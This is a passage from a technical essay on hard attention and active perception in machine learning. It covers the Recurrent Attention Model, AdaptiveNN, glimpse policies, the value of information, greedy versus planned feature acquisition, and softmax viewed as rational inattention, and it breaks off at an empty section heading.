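The best-known early glimpse model is the Recurrent Attention Model (RAM), which Mnih, Heess and colleagues tested mainly on handwritten digits in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). RAM sees a picture through a sensor that cuts out a small square at full resolution around a given location. The sensor can also cut out larger squares around the same point, each twice as wide as the last, and shrink them to the size of the smallest. The resulting glimpse is sharp in the middle and blurred further out, a little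 like human vision. With squares 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide, a glimpse holds 3 × 144 = 432 numbers, whereas a 60-by-60 picture has 3,600 pixels.

A small network turns the glimpse and its coordinates into a feature vector. A recurrent network then combines this vector with its memory of earlier glimpses, which consists of 256 numbers in the digit experiments. A location network uses the updated memory to compute the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of fixed width, and RAM draws its next location from that distribution. After a set number of glimpses, a classifier predicts the digit from the memory. RAM receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no reward at earlier steps.

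Mnih and colleagues describe this as a special case of a POMDP, and the parts correspond closely:

| Part of a POMDP | In RAM, when it classifies a picture |
|---|---|
| State | The contents of the picture, which RAM never receives in full |
| Actions | The next location, and the digit it names at the end |
| Transition rule | The picture stays the same whatever RAM does |
| Observation rule | The picture and the location together determine the glimpse |
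| Reward rule | 1 for the correct digit, otherwise 0 |
| Belief | No explicit probabilities; the memory has to do this job |

The last row fits least well. A true belief contains everything from the past that is needed to make the best decision, but 256 learned numbers are not guaranteed to.

Ordinary backpropagation can train the classifier, the memory and the network that processes the glimpses, because the correct digit is known. Nobody knows the correct locations, so REINFORCE trains the location network from the reward alone.

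### The digit results of 2014

The table gives the percentage of digits that each network got wrong. In the "translated" task, the digit is somewhere in a larger blank picture. The "cluttered" tasks add fragments of other digits.

| Task | Whole picture, fully connected | Whole picture, convolutional | RAM, 4 glimpses | RAM, 6 glimpses | RAM, 8 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred, 28 × 28 | 1.35 | – | 1.73 | 1.29 | – |
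| Translated, 60 × 60 | 3.7 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 1.84 |
| Cluttered, 60 × 60 | 13.2 | 7.83 | 7.1 | 5.88 | 5.23 |
| Cluttered, 100 × 100 | – | 16.51 | 14.95 | 11.58 | 10.83 |

RAM's lead is surprising, because a network that gets the whole picture could in principle do everything RAM does. Mnih and colleagues suggest that RAM can ignore clutter by not looking at it, while the other networks have to learn to disregard it. But these networks were small even for 2014, and the convolutional one had a single convolutional layer. The results show that a narrow sensor doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on such tasks, though they are little evidence of how RAM would compare with a modern image network.

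The results also don't show whether RAM looked in good places. On centred digits, with an 8 by 8 pixel sensor, one glimpse at a random location gave an error of 42.85%, and a second glimpse reduced it to 6.27%. Some of that improvement must come from seeing twice as many pixels. The tables include no network that takes several random glimpses, so they can't separate the benefit of choosing where to look from the benefit of seeing more.

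### AdaptiveNN's glance, fixations and stopping rule

Mnih and colleagues also reported preliminary experiments in which the model could decide to stop looking and answer. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes this ability a central part of AdaptiveNN, a framework built around full-size image networks.

AdaptiveNN first runs a shrunken copy of the whole picture through a network to produce a map of features, its internal representation of the scene. Two small networks take this map as input. The *value network* predicts how much the answer would improve if the model looked at more places. If the prediction is at or below a threshold, AdaptiveNN stops and answers from the current map. Otherwise, the *policy network* supplies the coordinates of the next fixation. AdaptiveNN cuts out a square patch there,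 runs it through a large image network and adds the resulting features to the corresponding part of the map. The value network then makes a new prediction from the updated map.

Wang and colleagues search for the thresholds that give the best accuracy for a given amount of computation, and users can switch between sets of thresholds without retraining the model. When computation is limited, AdaptiveNN uses fewer fixations on easy pictures than on harder ones, such as those where the object is small, distant or seen from an unusual angle.

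AdaptiveNN receives the entire scene at low resolution, so its fixations add detail, although Wang and colleagues write that it never senses the scene in its entirety.

### Theorem 1

The training objective is the expected task loss, which for classification measures how little probability the model gave to the correct label. During training, the number of fixations that count, $t_o$, comes from a fixed distribution over 1 to *T*. Write $\ell_t$ for the loss after *t* fixations, $l_t$ for the location of fixation *t*, *X* for the picture and ∇ for the derivative with respect to all the model's parameters θ. Theorem 1 then states that

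$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(t_o=t)\,\nabla\ell_t}_{\text{representation learning}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{t'=t}^{T}P(t_o=t')\,\ell_{t'}\Big)\nabla\log p(l_t\mid l_{1:t-1},X)}_{\text{reinforcement learning}}$$

The first term holds the locations fixed and trains the model to make better use of what it saw there. The second term is a policy gradient, which makes a location less likely when high losses followed it and more likely when low losses did.

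The proof begins with the product rule. With only one fixation, the expected loss is $\int p_\theta(l)\,\ell_\theta(l)\,dl$, and the parameters θ appear in it twice, once in the probability of looking at *l* and once in the loss after looking there. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla\int p_\theta(l)\,\ell_\theta(l)\,dl=\int p_\theta(l)\,\nabla\ell_\theta(l)\,dl+\int \ell_\theta(l)\,\nabla p_\theta(l)\,dl$$

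The first integral is already an average over sampled fixations, and the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$ turns the second into one too. For several fixations, the log-probability of the whole sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the loss after $t'$ fixations multiplies one term for each fixation up to $t'$. The term for fixation $t$ is thus multiplied only by the losses from step $t$ onwards, since a look can't affect an earlier answer. The proof also uses the fact that $t_o$ does not depend on the locations.

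Suppose *T* is 3, each length is equally likely, and the losses after one, two and three fixations are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The inner sum is (1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.7 for the first fixation, (0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.3 for the second, and 0.3/3 = 0.1 for the third. An early fixation therefore also gets credit or blame for the losses after later ones.

The stopping rule comes from the value network, which learns separately to predict how much further the loss will fall. The rule is not part of the theorem.

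### Where the reward comes from

Wang and colleagues call the second term "self-rewarding", because the reward is just the task loss with its sign reversed. Nobody had to design a bonus for good looking. A small example shows why the term appears anyway. A model looks left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, and its loss is 0.2 after looking left and 1.0 after looking right. The expected loss is

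$$0.6\times 0.2+0.4\times 1.0=0.52$$

The model can reduce the expected loss by getting better at interpreting what it sees on either side, which is the first term of the theorem. It can also reduce the loss by looking left more often. If a softmax produces the two probabilities, raising the score for "left" changes the expected loss at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −0.192, which is the second term. Without this term, the gradient would ignore how the parameters affect where the model looks.

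The second term appears only if the model samples its fixations from a distribution that its own parameters control. If the locations came from a fixed grid, or from a random number generator that training couldn't change, $\nabla\log p$ would be zero and only representation learning would remain. The term would also disappear if the network computed each location without sampling and cut out the patch by smooth interpolation, because the effect of moving the patch would then be part of the ordinary gradient.

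The locations in AdaptiveNN are continuous, although Wang and colleagues describe choosing fixations as a discrete optimisation problem. As in RAM, the policy network outputs the centre of a Gaussian, and during training the model draws coordinates from it. The theorem therefore requires random sampling and probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters, but not a finite list of places. At test time, AdaptiveNN skips the draw and looks at the centre, and the location still determines what the model receives.

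The update rule for the hard captioning model also splits into a backpropagation term and a REINFORCE term, although that model doesn't choose which parts of the image to observe.

AdaptiveNN's training departs from the theorem. Wang and colleagues reward each fixation for reductions in the loss, and a discount factor γ sets how much weight later reductions get. The reward depends only on the immediate result at γ = 0 and only on the final result at γ = 1. They train the policy with PPO, a more elaborate policy gradient method than REINFORCE, and add two losses for the image networks.

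### Similar accuracy with less computation

Wang and colleagues compared AdaptiveNN with ordinary networks of the same types, which process the whole picture. They used ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, and measured computation in billions of arithmetic operations per picture (GFLOPs).

| Test | Ordinary network | Its accuracy | Its computation | AdaptiveNN at similar accuracy | Saving |
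|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DeiT-S (a transformer) | 81.6% | 15.5 | 2.86 | 5.4× |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79.1% | 12.1 | 3.37 | 3.6× |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 90.2% | about 76 | about 2.7 | 27.9× |

Wang and colleagues measured the reduction in computation on ImageNet against the most accurate and compute-intensive settings they tried for the ordinary networks. On six tests that require fine distinctions, such as telling apart similar species of birds, AdaptiveNN reduced computation by a factor of 5.8 to 8.2.

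The savings were largest for recognising small speed-limit signs in road scenes of 960 by 1,280 pixels. Most of an ordinary network's computation there goes to road, sky and trees. The test was small, though, with 747 pictures for training and 648 for validation. Saving operations also isn't the same as saving time, because AdaptiveNN has to finish processing one fixation before it can choose the next.

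One test compared AdaptiveNN directly with RAM. Each picture contained 6 to 10 digits on a black background, and the model had to locate all the digits that a task specified. AdaptiveNN succeeded in about 90% of cases, while RAM and a successor to it generally succeeded in no more than about 20%. Wang and colleagues used small image networks to keep the comparison fair, so bigger networks probably don't explain the gap. The initial glance might explain it, since AdaptiveNN can see roughly where the digits are before its first fixation.

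### Glimpses chosen as experiments

A model can be accurate without looking in the right places, because a strong classifier can make up for poor looking. When Wang and colleagues asked 39 people to tell AdaptiveNN's fixations from human ones, they were right about half the time, as if guessing. But human-like fixations don't show that a model looks in the right places either, because people may not look at the most informative places for a given task.

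*Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training* (Harvey, Teng and Wood, 2019) calculates where a model should look using Bayesian experimental design, a theory of how to choose the experiment that will reveal the most about an unknown quantity. Here the experiment is a glimpse, and the unknown quantity is the picture's label. The best location is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the label on average, measured by entropy.

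Suppose a model puts the probability that the person in a photograph is smiling at 50%, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If a glimpse of the mouth would move that probability to either 90% or 10%, the expected entropy afterwards is 0.47 bits. If a glimpse of an ear would move it only to 55% or 45%, the expected entropy is 0.99 bits, so the mouth is the better place to look.

The hard part is estimating what a glimpse would show before taking it. For photographs of faces, Harvey and colleagues generated 1.5 million artificial faces and searched them for ones that matched the parts already seen. For each possible location, they simulated the next glimpse on these matching faces and estimated how uncertain the label would still be. They chose the location with the lowest average uncertainty and repeated this until they had five glimpses. They call the sequences only near-optimal because the calculation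 relies on approximations and chooses one glimpse at a time. Computing 600 sequences for one facial attribute took about ten days on a graphics processor.

RAM's glimpses on these faces differed from the calculated ones. It learned to take its first glimpse at the same location in every picture, which is reasonable because it has no information about the picture at that point. Its later glimpses were spread almost evenly over the image. When Harvey and colleagues gave the same kind of network some near-optimal glimpse sequences as examples during training, its later glimpses went to the face's informative regions. Training took 3,500 steps on average instead of 24,000, not counting the computation of the sequences.

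Accuracy, however, hardly changed, averaging 87.1% with the examples and 86.7% without them across 40 attributes. On a test with 200 species of birds, where both networks had the same pretraining, the one with examples learned much faster but ended up slightly behind RAM, at 55.4% against 56.3%. Examples that followed a sensible human rule, sending the network to the beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet in that order, gave only 52.0%. So RAM could reach respectable accuracy without learning much about where to look.

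### The same classifier for every policy

Rangrej and Clark (2021), in *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*, tested where glimpse models look separately from how well they classify. They trained an ordinary image classifier on complete pictures. Then they let several glimpse models choose where to look, blacked out everything each model hadn't looked at, and used that same classifier on what remained.

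They compared their own model with RAM, with random glimpses, and with RAM+, a version of RAM that learns to classify after every glimpse instead of only after the last. Their model is based on the same theory of experimental design, but it does the calculation while it looks. It generates 20 guesses at the features of the parts it hasn't seen, calculates the expected change in its prediction from each possible glimpse, and looks where that change is largest.

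RAM and RAM+ chose better glimpses than chance on photographs of house numbers, but worse ones on four sets of natural photographs. Rangrej and Clark point out that natural photographs often contain several objects, or repeated patterns such as a spider's web, so a random glimpse has a good chance of landing on something useful. Their own model beat random glimpses on all five sets, so choosing where to look can still help on natural photographs.

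The test isn't perfectly neutral. The shared classifier learned from complete pictures, so a mostly black picture is an unusual input for it, and some patterns of glimpses may suit it better regardless of how informative they are. But this problem affected all the policies, and it doesn't obviously favour random ones.

Their model is also unusual in that it learned to choose what to observe next without reinforcement learning. Its training objective is fully differentiable, so it needed no policy gradient.

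AdaptiveNN did better than RAM on this question. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on features from the fixations alone, with the same number of fixations for every picture. Their learned policy clearly beat random fixations and every other method they tried, including Gumbel-softmax and a spatial transformer, which moves the patch by smooth interpolation. Neither of those two methods improved much on random fixations. AdaptiveNN's policy used a glance at the whole scene, which RAM did not get in Rangrej and Clark's comparison. That may explain much of the difference, though neither study tested it.

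### A picture that is already in memory

One could object that RAM's restricted view is artificial, because the complete picture is always in the computer's memory and the designers could have given it to the model. If the hard captioning model doesn't decide what to observe because it could have used all its features, the same should be true of RAM.

The objection confuses what the designer could read with what the model receives. If someone replaced every pixel outside RAM's 8-by-8 glimpses with noise and kept the random draws the same, RAM would look in the same places and give the same answer, because it never receives those pixels. The same change to a photograph would alter the hard captioning model's feature vectors, its starting state and the weights from which it samples. AdaptiveNN is in between. Its first fixation depends on its glance at a shrunken copy of the picture, so a change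 outside its fixations matters only if it is still visible in that copy.

*Attentional Network for Visual Object Detection* shows why the image file's location in memory is the wrong test of whether a model sees only the places it looks at. Hara, Liu and colleagues (2017) used REINFORCE to train a network to place a sequence of glimpses around a possible object. But a convolutional network processes the whole picture first, and each glimpse only collects features from the finished map. The part of the system that places the glimpses receives a limited selection of features, but the system as a whole has already processed the full picture, so its glimpses are more like the captioning model's samples than RAM's glimpses.

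The objection is right that the designers chose the restriction. A 28-by-28 digit has only 784 pixels, and a small network can easily process them all. For large road scenes, the restriction at least saves a lot of computation. Sometimes no complete image is available, and Rangrej and Clark give the examples of a self-driving car in unknown territory and urgent aerial photography for a rescue. RAM could in principle work with a movable camera in such cases, since it needs only the patch at a given location. AdaptiveNN would also need a wide, blurry view for its initial glance.

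When RAM looks at the wrong part of a still image, it can look elsewhere in the same image at the next glimpse. Mnih and colleagues also trained it on a simple video game, where the screen changes between glimpses and a missed frame can't be seen again. A ball one pixel in size falls down a 24-by-24 screen, bouncing off the sides, and the model moves a paddle to catch it. The model can locate the ball exactly only when the ball is within the sharp 6-by-6 centre of its sensor. Although the only reward was for a catch, the best model learned to follow the ball with its sensor as it neared the bottom, and caught it about 85% of the time.

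## What does a cost of looking add, and when does it call for planning?

RAM takes a fixed number of glimpses at each digit, so it only has to choose where to aim them. A doctor ordering tests also has to judge whether another test is worth its cost. If looks were free and unlimited, a system could look everywhere before it answered, and the order wouldn't matter. A cost for each look, or a limit on the number of looks, prevents it from looking everywhere.

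### What a look is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain in the quality of a later decision from making an observation first. Howard (1966) gave the idea its standard form in *Information Value Theory*. If *a* is the decision, *R(a)* its reward and *o* the observation, then

$$\text{value of information}=\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a)\mid o]\Big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

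The first term is the average result of making the best decision after each possible observation. The second is the best average result one can get without looking.

Suppose a picture belongs to class A with probability 0.6 and to class B with probability 0.4, and a right answer gets a reward of 1. Without looking, the best answer is A, which gets an average reward of 0.6. A look that reveals the class for certain raises this to 1, so looking is worthwhile only if its cost is less than 0.4. A cost of 0.3 leaves a net reward of 0.7, while a cost of 0.5 leaves 0.5, which is worse than answering A without looking.

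If the look gives the right class only 80% of the time, following it earns 0.8, so the look is worth 0.2. At 60% accuracy it is worth nothing. A reading of "A" raises the probability of A to 0.69, and a reading of "B" lowers it to 0.5, so A is never a worse answer than B and the reading can't improve the decision. The look still reduces uncertainty, from 0.971 bits of entropy to 0.943 on average. That reduction is a small gain under the rule Harvey and colleagues use to choose glimpses, which minimises expected entropy.

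### Whether, where and when to stop

A cost creates three choices, which can depend on one another: whether to look at all, where to look, and when to stop and answer. In the two-class example, suppose the perfect look costs 0.25 and the 80% look, at another part of the picture, costs 0.05. Either look alone gives an expected accuracy of 0.75 after subtracting its cost. Taking the 80% look first, and the perfect look only if the first reads "B", gives 0.76. After an "A", the probability of A is 0.86, so the perfect look would add only 0.14, less than its cost. After a "B", the probability of B is 0.73, so the perfect look adds 0.27, slightly more than its cost. AdaptiveNN's stopping rule makes a similar comparison using a learned estimate.

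Researchers study such problems under the name *active feature acquisition*, where a feature can be a blood test, a patch of a picture or the answer to a question. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe them as a kind of POMDP. The hidden state contains the class and the features that the system has not yet seen. Each action either reveals one feature, at that feature's cost, or stops and gives an answer. Looking never changes the patient or the picture. The usual aim is to minimise

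$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of the final answer}+\alpha\times\text{total cost of the looks}\big]$$

sometimes with a hard limit on the total cost for each case. The number α sets how much accuracy a look must add to justify its cost. With α alone, the system can spend more on difficult cases and less on easy ones. A hard limit is easier to understand but may cut off a case that needed one more test.

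The idea that a machine should control its sensors as part of perceiving came earlier in robotics. Ruzena Bajcsy's *Active Perception* (1988) helped make the study of control strategies for perception a research programme. An ordinary camera, which only receives light, can take part in active perception if the system changes the camera's position or focus on purpose, guided by what it has perceived so far. Such changes are look actions. Bajcsy's sense of "active" differs from the one engineers already used when they called radar an active sensor because it sends out a signal.

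### Rewards for certainty

In a standard POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the action. That fits a driver who wants to get past the lorry and needs information only for that. It fits less well when knowing something is the goal, as it is for a robot sent to map a building. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López et al., 2010) lets the reward depend on the belief itself. For example, the reward can be minus the entropy, so that a belief of 50% earns −1 and a belief of 90% earns −0.47. The paper shows that many existing solution methods can be adapted if the reward is a convex function of the belief, which means that blending two beliefs never earns more than the average of what they earn separately.

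In active feature acquisition, the same reward can arise without anyone adding it. Aronsson and colleagues point out that if the final answer is a set of class probabilities, scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, then the expected reward for stopping is exactly minus the entropy. Certainty is rewarded in this case because it improves the answer.

The two can diverge under other scoring rules. The 60% look above increases certainty but not the expected number of right answers, so a system rewarded for certainty might take it despite a small cost, while one rewarded only for right answers would not. They can also diverge when time matters. A driver who keeps looking until certain of every car's position may no longer have room to change lanes.

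Some systems also reward each look for the uncertainty it removes, so the learner gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end. Aronsson and colleagues warn that this can encourage short-sighted policies, because a useful first look may remove no uncertainty about the class.

### Two looks that are useless alone

Suppose two lamps hang at opposite ends of a hall. Each is red or green with equal probability, independently of the other, and a system has to say whether they match. The class is the *exclusive-or* of two fair bits, which is true when exactly one of them is true. A right answer earns 1 and each look at a lamp costs 0.1.

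Seeing that the left lamp is red leaves the chance of a correct answer at 0.5, because the right lamp is still equally likely to be red or green. Seeing both lamps raises it to 1. Adding a third place to look makes the problem harder for one-step reasoning. This is a faulty indicator that gives the correct answer 65% of the time and also costs 0.1.

| Plan | Chance of a right answer | Cost of looks | Net reward |
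|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Look at one lamp | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Look at the indicator | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Look at both lamps | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

An agent that reasons one step ahead compares answering now with looking once and then answering. Without the indicator, it guesses at once because neither lamp seems worth looking at on its own. With the indicator, it looks in the wrong place by taking the 65% reading, then stops too early because a single lamp still adds nothing.

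Aronsson and colleagues write the correct calculation as a recursion. Let $V_k(b)$ be the best net reward from belief *b* when at most *k* more looks are possible, $c_a$ the cost of look *a*, with α set to 1, and $b'$ the belief after that look. Then

$$V_k(b)=\max\Big\{V_0(b),\;\max_a\big(-c_a+\mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(b')]\big)\Big\}$$

Here $V_0(b)$ is the expected reward for answering now. With the two lamps alone, $V_1$ at the start is the larger of 0.5 and −0.1 + 0.5, which is 0.5. Once the system has seen one lamp, $V_1$ is the larger of 0.5 and −0.1 + 1, which is 0.9. So $V_2$ at the start is the larger of 0.5 and −0.1 + 0.9, which is 0.8. One-step reasoning uses $V_1$ at every point, so it never computes $V_2$.

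This is a *planning problem*, a decision problem in which the best present action depends on the actions that will follow it. If the system is allowed only one look, its best action is to guess, but if it is allowed two, its best action is to look at a lamp, even though that first look will show it the same thing in either case. The cost of a look also affects the best first action. At 0.3 a look, seeing both lamps nets only 0.4, less than the 0.5 expected from guessing. But if the system had already seen one lamp, looking at the other would still be worth the 0.3, because it raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 1.

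### The same result from a fixed routine

A system can earn 0.8 on the lamp problem, the maximum possible, by following a simple routine: look left, look right, and say whether the colours match. It never has to compare one sequence of looks with another. Training by policy gradient could produce this routine, because runs that included both looks would earn more than runs that didn't. Aronsson and colleagues note that any deterministic policy for acquiring features can be drawn as a decision tree, in which each observation leads to the next look or to an answer. Following a finished tree requires no planning, even if building it took a lot of calculation.

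A *planner* compares possible sequences of looks when it has to act. For example, Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers have applied to feature acquisition, simulates many sequences from the current belief, records how well they turn out, and takes the first look that did best on average.

The planner and the routine behave identically in the lamp example. Raising the penalty for each look to 0.3 would separate them, because the planner would guess at once, while the routine would still look twice and lose 0.6 to gain 0.5. Even this test isn't conclusive, because a policy trained with many different penalties could have learned to stop looking above 0.25 without planning. So the fact that a task calls for planning doesn't prove that the system solving it plans. Whether such tasks tend to produce planners is a separate question.

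Settling for learned responses is also more practical, because the exact recursion has to assign a value to every situation that looking could lead to. With 20 yes-or-no features, each of which can be unseen, seen as yes or seen as no, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible situations.

### When one step at a time is good enough

Greedy looking, which always takes the look with the largest immediate expected gain, comes with a guarantee under some conditions. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified the main one. Write $\Delta(e\mid\psi)$ for the expected gain from observing *e* when the observations so far are ψ. The objective is *adaptive submodular* if

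$$\Delta(e\mid\psi)\ge\Delta(e\mid\psi')$$

whenever ψ′ contains everything in ψ and possibly more. In words, an observation never gains expected value because other observations came first. Their example is a system that places sensors one at a time and learns after each placement whether the sensor works. As the working sensors cover more ground, a further sensor can be expected to add less.

If expected gains are also never negative, the greedy policy with *k* looks achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with *k* looks. The best policy's *k* looks can't add more than *k* times the greedy policy's next expected gain, because no look becomes more valuable later. Each greedy look therefore closes, on average, at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best policy's expected value. With five looks, at most (4/5)⁵, or about 33%, of the gap remains.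 If the greedy policy gets twice as many looks as the best policy, the guarantee rises to 86%.

The lamps break the condition. If the gain is the increase in the chance of a correct answer, looking at the right lamp gains 0 at the start and 0.5 once the left lamp is visible. The argument for the guarantee then fails at its first step, because no single look gains anything at the start but two looks together gain 0.5. Golovin and Krause describe more extreme cases as treasure hunts, where groups of observations together encode the location of a prize. They prove that no efficient algorithm, including a planner with limited computing time, can come close to the best policy on all such problems unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

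Many systems choose the look that gives the most information about the class. Aronsson and colleagues point out that this objective is not adaptive submodular in general, even if the features are independent within each class. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) constructed problems with *n* possible explanations in which this rule costs on the order of *n*/log *n* times as much as the best policy. They attribute this to tests that are far more useful together than separately.

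Their remedy changes what the greedy rule counts. The new rule lists every pair of explanations from different classes, weights each pair by the product of their probabilities, and selects the test that eliminates the most weight per unit of cost. For the lamps, the explanations are red-red, red-green, green-red and green-green. Four pairs combine a match with a mismatch, each with a weight of 1/16. Seeing that the left lamp is red leaves only the pair of red-red and red-green, so the first look eliminates three pairs and the second eliminates the last one. The gains now shrink from one look to the next, as they should, and the greedy rule selects the first look.

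This score is adaptive submodular, so Golovin and colleagues can bound the greedy rule's cost relative to that of the best policy for finding the class. But the rule still doesn't plan ahead. If the hall also contained a coin unrelated to the lamps, a first look at the coin would eliminate as much weight as a first look at a lamp, because half of all the explanations would have the coin the other way up. The score also favors looking until the class is certain, regardless of what that certainty is worth. At a cost of 0.3 per look, following the rule would still mean looking at both lamps, even though guessing is better.

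### Tests that need a look ahead

In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for acquiring features on eleven datasets. They built one of them, CUBE-NM, so that the best first look gives no information about the class. Each example has a *context* number and several blocks of ten features. The context identifies the only block that contains clues to the class. A one-step rule assigns no value to looking at the context, so it searches the blocks without information about which one matters.

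Schütz and colleagues prove that with *n* contexts, no noise and equal costs, the one-step rule needs 13(2*n* + 1)/16 looks on average to identify the class. That is 5.69 looks with three contexts and 8.94 with five, as in their experiments. The best policy needs 3.25 looks on average for any *n* of two or more.

Learning to take that first look proved difficult. Schütz and colleagues plotted the choices of four methods. Only one, which used reinforcement learning, took the context consistently, and it didn't always take it first. Another reinforcement learning method never took it. AACO, which looks ahead by comparing fixed sets of features, never took it either, but still did better than the one-step methods.

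AACO's result shows that comparing fixed sets of looks is only one way of looking ahead. That method would solve the lamp problem, because the system can choose both looks in advance. In CUBE-NM, where to look next depends on what the context reveals. A fixed set can't make use of that, and Schütz and colleagues say that AACO will provably never take the context first.

On the other datasets, one-step methods were often among the best. AACO did clearly better on small pictures of clothing and on data from a clinical trial, but the reinforcement learning methods' results often varied a lot between training runs. Even using the same fixed list of features for every case worked well on some medical and marketing data. Schütz and colleagues conclude that many real datasets have little structure that rewards planning, and one-step methods take much less time to train.

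*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) suggests why. Repeated one-step choice can be close to optimal if features contribute to the prediction more or less independently, if later observations hardly affect which look is best now, or if costs are nearly uniform. Uniform costs can't be enough on their own, since both lamps cost the same and one-step choice still fails.

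Whether planning helps can also depend on the budget. In *BRiG-AFA* (2026), a method that looks several steps ahead was less accurate than a one-step method on particle physics data with budgets of 2 and 4 looks, but more accurate with 8 and 16. This is weak evidence because each method had only three training runs. An ideal planner would do at least as well as a one-step rule on the same budget, so the multi-step method's lower accuracy at small budgets presumably comes from errors in learning or from chance.

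### Softmax as the answer to an optimisation problem

One objection to separating soft attention from paid looking is that softmax solves an optimisation problem of its own. Among all sets of weights $a_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1, softmax gives the one that maximises

$$\sum_i a_is_i+H(a),\qquad H(a)=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i$$

The first term favours items with high scores, and the second, the entropy, favours spreading the weight. Litman's paper on attention and optimal transport builds on this fact. To see why it holds, write $p_i$ for the softmax weights and *Z* for the sum of the exponentials, so that $s_i=\log p_i+\log Z$. Substituting gives

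$$\sum_i a_is_i+H(a)=\log Z-\sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{p_i}$$

The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *a* equals *p*. For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 give 1.575 + 0.832 = 2.41. Putting all the weight on the first item gives 2, and equal weights give 2.10.

The objection gets stronger with *rational inattention*, a theory in economics that goes back to Christopher Sims. It assumes that people make the best use of a limited ability to process information, which the theory measures in the same units as entropy. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider an agent that has to pick one of several options without knowing their payoffs $v_i$. It can learn about them in any way it likes, at a price of λ per unit of information. If the options look alike beforehand,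 the agent's best strategy picks option *i* with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

This is softmax. If some options look better beforehand, each exponential is also multiplied by a factor that reflects this. The agent sometimes chooses badly because learning more would have taken more effort than it was worth.

Suppose the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0 in an unknown order, every order is equally likely, and λ is 1. The agent then picks the best option with probability 0.665, the middle one with 0.245 and the worst with 0.090, which are the same as the attention weights above. Its average payoff is 1.575, or 1.309 after subtracting the information cost of 0.266, compared with 1 if it had no information. Learning the full order would cost log 6 = 1.79, so the agent chooses to learn only part of it.

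An attention head has computed all its scores before softmax produces any weights, whereas the agent must incur a cost to learn about its payoffs. The entropy term in the agent's problem comes from that cost, because choosing the best option more reliably requires more information. In attention, the entropy term is part of a mathematical description of softmax, and the network incurs no corresponding cost.

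A defender could reply that Sims was also concerned with information that people could easily get, such as a figure in a newspaper they don't bother to read. The scarce resource is then the capacity to process it. Harvey and colleagues define soft attention similarly, as the control of limited computing resources applied to a full input. But if λ doubles to 2, the agent's probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and it acquires only 0.078 units of information instead of 0.266. Doubling the number that divides the attention scores changes the weights to the same three values but saves the head no computation.

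The formula also describes systems that have no information to acquire. An agent that knows every payoff will choose with softmax probabilities if its tastes vary randomly according to the noise distribution used in the Gumbel method for drawing a random item. In physics, the same expression gives the probability that a system at a fixed temperature is in each of its energy states, with temperature in the place of λ. A gas molecule can have a 66.5% chance of being in its lowest state without gathering information about its states or deciding whether to examine them.

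## Can weighting information already received be an action?

The division between weighting and looking has so far depended on whether new information arrives. Human attention makes that division harder to defend, because people can shift their attention on purpose and with effort without moving their eyes or changing the light that reaches the retina. If such a shift is an action, perhaps a transformer also acts when its attention weights change.

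### Two films in the same place

In 1975, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen used half-silvered mirrors to show people two overlapping films, one of a hand-clapping game and the other of a ball game. People could easily follow either film and ignore the other, and they could switch whenever they liked, without a cue, but they were bad at following both at once. They could not have separated the overlapping films by moving their eyes. *Attention in the predictive mind* (Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole, 2017) uses the experiment as a clear case of voluntary attention.

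A made-up scoring rule turns this into a decision problem. Suppose each film contains one event, and a viewer earns 3 points for reporting the one in the ball game and 1 point for the one in the hand game. She notices 90% of events in the film she follows and 20% of events in the other. Following the ball game earns her 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9 points on average, and following the hand game earns her 1.5. Even the better option earns 0.7 points less than the 3.6 she would average if she could notice 90% of events in both films. The two options differ in value even though the same light reaches her eyes in both.

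Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, counts deliberately focusing attention as a mental action, like mental arithmetic or trying to recall a scene. A mental action has no motor output and doesn't change what reaches the senses, but it has a conscious goal, comes with a sense of effort, and is something the person can stop. Mind wandering lacks these features, so Metzinger calls it mental behaviour. An attention head wouldn't qualify as acting by this standard, since it can't stop its own calculation. That doesn't settle whether weighting information is an action, though, because a system with no conscious goals can still face a decision problem, as the security camera on a timer showed.

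### Kicking one of two balls

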